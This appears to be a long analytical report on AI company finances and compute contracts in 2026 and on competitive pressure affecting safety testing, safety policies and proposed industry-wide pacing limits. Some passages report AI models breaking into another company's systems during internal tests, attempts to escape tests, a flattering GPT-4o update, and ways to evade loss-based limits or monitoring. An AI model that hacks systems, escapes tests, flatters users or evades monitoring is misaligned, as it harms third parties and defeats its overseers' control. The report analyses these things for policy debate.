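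Anthropic probably accepted the high price because it needed computing immediately. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, about half of its $9.9 billion computing bill. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX earned almost the same amount, $5.03 billion, from an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic.

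Anthropic may have supplied more than a third of SpaceX's revenue, which would give SpaceX a strong reason to continue the agreements. But SpaceX could give notice if it wanted the chips for Grok, and Anthropic might lose the capacity before its new data centres were ready. Anthropic expects to make nearly all the payments under commitments that are conditional or that one side can end after September 2027, several months after the SpaceX agreements could finish.

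### Sales through Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google also became Anthropic's most important sales channels. Their share of its sales rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, according to 龙. Applied to the annual revenue that Rijo reports, the shares give these amounts:

| Year | Total revenue | Share through Amazon and Google | Sales through them | Other sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m | 11% | $5m | $36m |
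| 2024 | $386m | 32% | $124m | $262m |
| 2025 | $4,585m | 47% | $2,160m | $2,425m |

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the cloud providers' sales networks as an advantage that no single organisation could easily copy. It also warns investors that the providers may have conflicts of interest. They can see its prices and contract terms, which could influence how much computing they give it and how actively they promote Claude. A Google salesperson who knew what a bank paid for Claude, for example, would know how cheaply to offer Gemini. Anthropic gives no example of a provider doing this, but says the companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

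Amazon and Google also collect customer payments on Anthropic's behalf. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and 60% of that was due through them, up from 42% a year earlier. A payment dispute with either company could therefore leave Anthropic short of cash even if its customers had paid on time.

Anthropic is most exposed to the risk that a supplier could reduce its computing or raise the price. Having several suppliers makes it less likely that Anthropic would lose all its computing at once, but chips are scarce and it could not quickly replace one of its largest suppliers. Harming Anthropic would also cause Amazon and Google to lose sales, computing revenue and part of the value of their shares in the company.

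### Google as its own backer

Google's advertising business produced enough cash to finance its models, so it did not need an outside investor such as Microsoft or Amazon. In 2025 Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion in cash, and it spent $91 billion, seven times OpenAI's revenue that year, on data centres, chips and other long-term assets.

Google also avoids some of its competitors' costs. It has designed TPUs for its own use for more than a decade, with help from Broadcom, and TSMC makes the chips. Nvidia keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. Google doesn't pay that margin on TPUs, although Broadcom does take a profit. Google still buys Nvidia chips, partly because many of its cloud customers want them.

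Owning the whole system also lets Google adapt chips and models to each other. If a new version of Gemini spends too long moving data between chips, Google can change the next TPU without negotiating with a supplier. Anthropic does similar work with Amazon on Trainium, but Amazon ultimately decides what to build.

By 2026 even Google's profits no longer comfortably covered its planned spending. In February Alphabet said it expected to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion on long-term assets that year, about twice as much as in 2025 and more than its operations had brought in. It raised more than $30 billion that month by selling bonds in several currencies, including a 100-year bond in sterling. Lenders accepted interest rates only slightly above those on government debt, because Alphabet could repay them from its existing businesses even if Gemini failed.

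Google's advantage is cheaper and more reliable funding, but its computing capacity is still limited. It has to divide its chips among Search, Gemini and cloud customers, and it can't use the TPUs it rents to Anthropic for its own models.

### What Google and Amazon gain from Anthropic

Suppose a bank spends $100 on Claude through Google's cloud. At the average rate for 2025, Google would keep $16 as a fee. If serving the model costs Anthropic 25% of the price, and it uses Google's chips, it would pay Google another $25. Google would then collect $41, and its shares in Anthropic would give it an interest in the rest. Google would have received the full $100 if the bank had chosen Gemini, but nothing if the bank had bought an OpenAI model from Microsoft.

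Anthropic's commitments also help Google plan its data centres, because Google knows it has a customer for part of the capacity it builds. The minimum of $121.3 billion, spread evenly over the contract, comes to about $16.5 billion a year, or 13% of Google Cloud's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic also expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031.

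Anthropic's agreements limit Google to 14.99% of the company and Amazon to 12%, although each investor can waive its own limit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market listing, stakes of those sizes would have been worth about $225 billion and $180 billion.

Amazon has reported much of this increase as profit. It recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. In one quarter of the first half of 2026, it booked more income from its Anthropic investment than from advertising, according to Rijo. Advertising was earning around $17 billion a quarter, so the gain was probably at least that large.

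These gains brought Amazon no cash, and their size depends partly on accounting judgements. When Anthropic became more valuable, its convertible notes produced a loss in its own accounts and a gain in Amazon's. But *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that their valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Such gains can also reverse, and losses on investments were one reason Alphabet's profit missed forecasts in the third quarter of 2026.

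Google and Amazon have financial stakes in Anthropic but do not control it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Google and Amazon influence Anthropic mainly through computing contracts, sales and conditional financing.

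### Payments for unused computing

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to spend a minimum amount whether or not it uses the computing. Anthropic says of the Google contract, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of services by July 2033, for example, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion, subject to certain exceptions. Amazon's contract has similar terms.

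Sean calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year, half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of September, Anthropic expected to pay suppliers $69.8 billion over the following 12 months, about five times the $13.8 billion in future purchases its customers had promised.

These contracts also affect prices. While Anthropic is short of computing capacity, it has little reason to offer discounts. If it had more capacity than customers wanted, it would still owe the minimum payments, so selling the excess at almost any discount would be better than leaving it idle. A fall in demand could therefore lead to much deeper price cuts than those of 2026.

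Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic tried to limit the risk of ordering too much computing by planning for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expected to beat that level nine times out of ten. At the end of that month, it had $54.6 billion in non-cancellable computing commitments. The total is now many times larger, so his remark is weak evidence of how cautious the current contracts are.

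Anthropic may also not get the computing. About $213.8 billion of its commitments are in contracts that one side has a right to end or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining financing, buildings or regulatory approval (Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026)). For instance, $34.9 billion of its agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure the lease for its facility. Anthropic would then owe less but would have to find the computing elsewhere.

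### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic's reported commitments nearly doubled between late September and early November 2026. Some of the increase came from new contracts, and some from a wider definition:

| Published | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518bn | Expected spending with six partners, from a confidential draft prospectus |
| 26 October | Up to $750bn | Kahn's total of cloud purchases and chip leases in the public prospectus |
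| 28 October | About $800bn | Mowshowitz's estimate from the same prospectus |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total of purchase and lease commitments |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | Anthropic's updated total |

The first figure, which news reports described as "at least" $518 billion, was not a true minimum. It consisted of $252.5 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, about $20 billion for capacity from the chip maker AMD, and up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX. Anthropic could cancel most of the SpaceX spending at short notice. Without SpaceX and AMD, the total was about $414 billion, which matches Anthropic's statement that it could not avoid about 80% of the $518 billion.

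Kahn makes a similar mistake when he gives "at least $389.9 billion" for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft in October. That sum includes $120.5 billion for SpaceX, which was a maximum. The minimums for the other three companies totaled $269.4 billion at the time.

The October prospectus left Anthropic's total blank, so Kahn and Mowshowitz worked from the individual contracts. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, which leaves as much as $275 billion for chip leases. The draft had listed $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, so additional leases probably account for much of the increase since then.

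The $895.4 billion total is broader still, including contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September and leases that have not begun, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. Anthropic could therefore pay more or less than $895.4 billion.

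### Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's burdens

At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take about 13 years to earn $895 billion, and OpenAI would take about 19 years to earn the $750 billion it reportedly planned to spend on computing. The two totals measure different things, so this comparison is not reliable evidence that OpenAI's burden is about 40% heavier.

Anthropic's figure is the total of signed contracts, some of which run until 2045. OpenAI's is a projection of spending up to 2030, which it had raised from $600 billion earlier in the year (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A July investor presentation put projected spending higher, at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In November 2025, Altman had spoken of $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI can change a projection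 without breaking a contract, but it has also signed large contracts that it may be unable to leave.

Looking only at the years to 2030 makes the comparison fairer:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the third-quarter pace | $67.8bn a year | $40bn a year |
| Total reported | $895.4bn | $750bn |
| Years of revenue, without growth | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| Years of revenue, with 50% annual growth | 5.0 | 5.7 |
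| Amount expected by the end of 2030 | $447.5bn | $750bn |
| That amount in years of current revenue | 6.6 | 18.8 |

OpenAI plans to spend almost three times as much by the end of 2030 as Anthropic has committed to, relative to each company's current sales. This comparison understates Anthropic's spending, because Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts before then, while OpenAI's plan already includes computing it has not yet ordered.

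Growth matters more than the difference in today's revenue, which is why lenders and suppliers care so much about whether that growth continues. If both companies' revenue rose by 50% a year, Anthropic would earn $895 billion in five years and OpenAI its $750 billion in less than six. Neither could spend all its revenue on computing, since it also has to pay staff and other costs.

Cancellation rights also reduce Anthropic's burden. Without the $213.8 billion that is conditional or that one side can cancel, its total falls to $681.6 billion, or about ten years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The same adjustment is impossible for OpenAI because it has not published its contracts.

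Anthropic can easily pay its bills in the near term. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion due over the next year. Paying will get harder later, as payments increase and new data centres have to earn enough to cover them.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The public offering and a private sale raised $107 billion in total, according to Pejic. That would cover about a year and a half of payments to suppliers at the rate expected for the next 12 months, but only 12% of Anthropic's total commitments.

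Anthropic's dependence on the cloud providers' money had begun to fall before the listing, which reduced it further. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion investment led by four investment firms, far more than Google and Amazon had put in that spring. Public investors are a larger source of the same kind of money, since they neither sell Anthropic computing nor tie their investment to data-centre milestones. Anthropic can now also sell more shares relatively quickly, if investors still want them.

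Google and Amazon gained a way to sell their non-voting Anthropic shares, which generally become ordinary voting shares when an unrelated investor buys them. Either company could therefore take profits on its investment while remaining Anthropic's supplier, and Anthropic would lose some of the protection that comes from a supplier owning a large part of it.

The listing left every minimum payment in place and made Anthropic's access to money depend more visibly on its results. The shares, sold at $83, soon fell to about $82, then rose above $110 on 1 December. At $83, Anthropic would have to sell about 120 million shares to raise $10 billion. At half that price, it would have to sell twice as many, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

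Pejic argues that Anthropic's listing also trapped OpenAI. Investors can now compare OpenAI with a competitor that has higher revenue and much smaller losses, so they may refuse to invest at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI last hoped for. He treats Anthropic's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion some had expected, as a sign of caution about the whole industry. But less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion, at $110 a share.

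OpenAI had also raised $122 billion privately in March, more than Anthropic raised in November, so it does not need a stock market listing to raise money on this scale. Pejic's argument is stronger on what that money will cost OpenAI. If investors value the company less than before, it will have to sell a larger stake to fund each new data centre, while Google can continue to pay for much of its computing with search advertising revenue.

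## Competitive pressure on release dates and safety commitments

A company acts under competitive pressure when it makes a decision it would not have made without a rival. The best evidence of this is an internal document, written when the decision was made, that names the rival as the reason. Public explanations from the people who decided are weaker evidence, because they can choose the reason that suits them. Anonymous accounts from employees are also weaker, because employees may not know why managers set a date. Timing alone is the weakest evidence, because a company that releases a product soon after a rival may have chosen the date months earlier.

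### Google's alarm and the launch of Bard

Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not make it generally available. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation, according to CNBC.

Google's approach changed within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. A "green lane" would speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical.

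Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its own in Bing. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard before its public launch had called it "a pathological liar" and "worse than useless". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, had overruled her team's risk assessment, which found that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experiment. Google said responsible AI remained a priority.

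The presentation is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how fast Google moved and how much risk it accepted. There is less evidence that Bard was too dangerous to release. Its worst known faults were false answers, which ChatGPT also gave.

Fear of rivals may also have influenced the release of ChatGPT itself. In February 2023, the New York Times cited unnamed people who said some OpenAI executives had worried that another company would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. According to the report, they therefore released an older model quickly, partly to collect feedback.

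### Shorter safety testing at OpenAI

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It gave its safety team about a week for the main tests of GPT-4o, according to a Washington Post report of July 2024. Employees told the newspaper that managers had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

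In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to assess new models from months to days, according to eight people familiar with the testing. They said that some testers of the o3 model had less than a week, and they blamed competition for the change. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

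Automation could explain part of the reduction, because a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. But prepared questions mostly reveal problems that someone has already thought of. Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to one tester who spoke to the Financial Times, so a one-week test would have missed them.

In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model called R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement is direct evidence that competition affected OpenAI's release plans, but it does not show that the company dropped any tests to meet the earlier dates. The evidence for that is still mainly anonymous accounts.

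### Safety documents that followed Google's releases

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Until then, anyone could use the model, but outside researchers could not see how Google had assessed its risks.

Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish the document when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to be open about its safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments.

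Timing is the only evidence of competitive pressure here. Competition could explain why Google released the model in March, but if Google had finished its tests by then, it could have published the results the same day. If it had not finished them, the delay is more serious. OpenAI also published the safety document for its research agent, Deep Research, about three weeks after launching the product in February 2025. Late documents at both companies are consistent with an industry in a hurry, but also with one that gave paperwork a low priority.

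### Policy clauses that refer to rivals

All three companies have written policies that match dangerous capabilities with safeguards. For example, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. All three policies have also allowed for the behaviour of other developers:

| Date | Company | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Limits could loosen in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
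| October 2024 | Anthropic | Safeguards could weaken if a rival reached a dangerous capability level without equivalent protection |
| February 2025 | Google | Adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No general promise to stop training alone when safeguards are inadequate |

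Under its clause, OpenAI promised that before changing its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a cyberattack, OpenAI's refusal to give them prevents few attacks. But a second source can still add to the danger, particularly if it is easier to use or has many more users. OpenAI would also have money at stake when deciding whether to use the clause. The clause is strong evidence that OpenAI is prepared to change its safeguards, but not that it has done so.

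In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had originally promised to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In the new version, it promised regular risk reports and safety goals, but promised a delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but denied that the change was a U-turn. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

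Kaplan's explanation is the clearest public evidence of competitive pressure on a safety commitment at any of the three companies, because a senior decision-maker named rivals as a reason for weakening a written promise. Anthropic also cited the lack of government rules and the difficulty of measuring whether a model was dangerous.

### Can a successful, careful developer raise standards?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few of these conversations. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

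OpenAI published a framework comparable to Anthropic's first scaling policy in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so either Anthropic's example or the government's request could explain it. Google and OpenAI also later adopted clauses about rivals that resembled the one Anthropic had written in 2024, so companies can copy exceptions as well as safeguards.

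In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training after several of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both companies asked the independent evaluation group METR to review the incidents. OpenAI introduced alerts that automatically pause a model if staff cannot resolve a concern within 30 minutes, and Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test.

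Nolan thought the two companies were competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Similar accidents could have led them to take similar precautions without any rivalry. Some people in the industry instead attributed the precautions to an open letter, signed by more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that asked the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary.

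The best-documented example of one company matching another's openness began in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the measurements gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and said he was "responding in kind". Because Kaplan stated this reason, the exchange is stronger evidence for a race to the top than the sequence of safety policies.

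Demand from business customers only partly supports the argument. A company that lets a coding agent into its systems will pay for one that doesn't delete its database, because the company itself would suffer the loss. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital, and many of the harms that safety policies address would likewise fall on other people. During the price war of 2026, the accounts of why large customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI concerned price and model quality, not safety policies.

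Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In one public example, in February 2026, it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government moved to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced its own military agreement, which Altman said prohibited the same two uses. Anthropic's position spread to a rival if those prohibitions are as strict as the ones it wanted, but if they are looser, it lost the customer without raising the standard.

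Anthropic's success may also make the race faster. Amodei accepts that a leading company can do more to pull others towards good practices but also speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race. Settling the argument would require knowing how quickly and carefully OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed. The copied practices show that standards can spread between rivals, but not whether the benefit outweighs the added speed.

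### What each source of income rewards

There is little direct evidence that a company's business model determines how careful it is, so what follows is mostly inference from how the companies earn money.

A company that depends on advertising needs a large audience that returns often, so it has reason to respond quickly when a rival's model attracts users, and to make its own model's answers pleasant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update because its measurements and trials with users looked good. ChatGPT carried no advertising then, but subscriptions can also encourage a company to optimise for users' approval. The case shows the risk of doing so, though not that a rival influenced the decision to release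 the update.

When customers pay by usage, developers earn more from models that complete valuable tasks and lose revenue if serious mistakes drive customers away. They also have an incentive to release models often. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, delaying it by six weeks would cost about $0.8 billion in lost revenue.

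Large fixed compute commitments increase the pressure not to delay a release, because payments continue during the delay. Anthropic had enough cash in late 2026 for a short pause, but a pause of a year or more would be much harder to afford. No published document shows that Anthropic released a model early to cover a payment.

Google did not need chatbot revenue in 2023 because it had profits from search. It still hurried to release Bard because ChatGPT threatened those profits.

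### Proposals for shared limits

By the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits that would apply to the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that development must slow down. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
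2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step needs government help partly because competitors that agree among themselves to delay products may break competition law. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

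On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for numerical limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they favoured perplexity as the shared measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

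Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to each token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is:

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

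Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures on 4 December but gave three reasons against relying on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan used OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

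| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Developers could also evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly, but it would still be good at science or programming. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none.

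Kaplan still objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

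Loss per token is hard to compare between companies even if nobody cheats. Suppose two companies' models predict text equally well, with an average loss of 1.2 per word. If one model splits each word into 1.2 tokens on average and the other into 1.5, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic first. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to oppose such a limit. But Kaplan's first objection is based on OpenAI's own losses, and Pachocki had also acknowledged that the measure misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies.

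### Why each company waits for the others

In its June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic explained why it was reluctant to pause alone. It wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. OpenAI likewise argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind.

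Anthropic's prospectus takes a similar position. Mowshowitz reads it as committing the company to embedded evaluators, but not to slowing development unless the rest of the industry does the same. He also reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore legally give up profit for safety, but they have no specific duty to slow development.

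A simple model shows why a company might want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Two developers share a market worth 10 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one slows down alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 8. Fast development also creates a risk of disaster, which subtracts 4 points from each company's total whether one or both develop fast.

| | B slows down | B continues |
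|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −2, B: 4 |
| **A continues** | A: 4, B: −2 | A: 1, B: 1 |

A does better by making the same choice as B. Slowing down earns A 5 points instead of 4 if B slows down, and continuing earns it 1 point instead of −2 if B continues. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, it expects 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points from slowing down and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from continuing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75%.

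More competitors make that confidence harder to reach. If A has three rivals and thinks each independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all three will is about 73%. Outside evaluators could help by showing each company what the others are doing.

Trust is not enough to keep the companies to the agreement if they think the danger is smaller. If each would lose 2 points in the disaster instead of 4, a company that continues while the other slows gets 6 points, compared with 5 if it also slows, so it gains 1 point by breaking the agreement. A penalty of 5 points would prevent this only if the chance of getting caught were above one in five. Altman and Brockman's proposal has no inspector or penalty, so it would work only if the companies considered the danger large and trusted one another.

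The argument against slowing alone also depends on a second fast developer adding no danger. Suppose instead that each developer that continues adds its own risk, which lowers both companies' payoffs by another 4 points. If B continues, A now gets −2 by slowing down and −3 by continuing, so A should slow down even alone. This version is a better fit for accidents during training and testing, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents happened separately. The original version better describes a dangerous ability that one company has already made available to everyone.

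OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down alone for short periods. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The pause may therefore have hurt OpenAI less than usual, since chips freed from training could have served paying customers. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. These pauses lasted weeks, too short to test whether either company would keep waiting while a rival took the lead.
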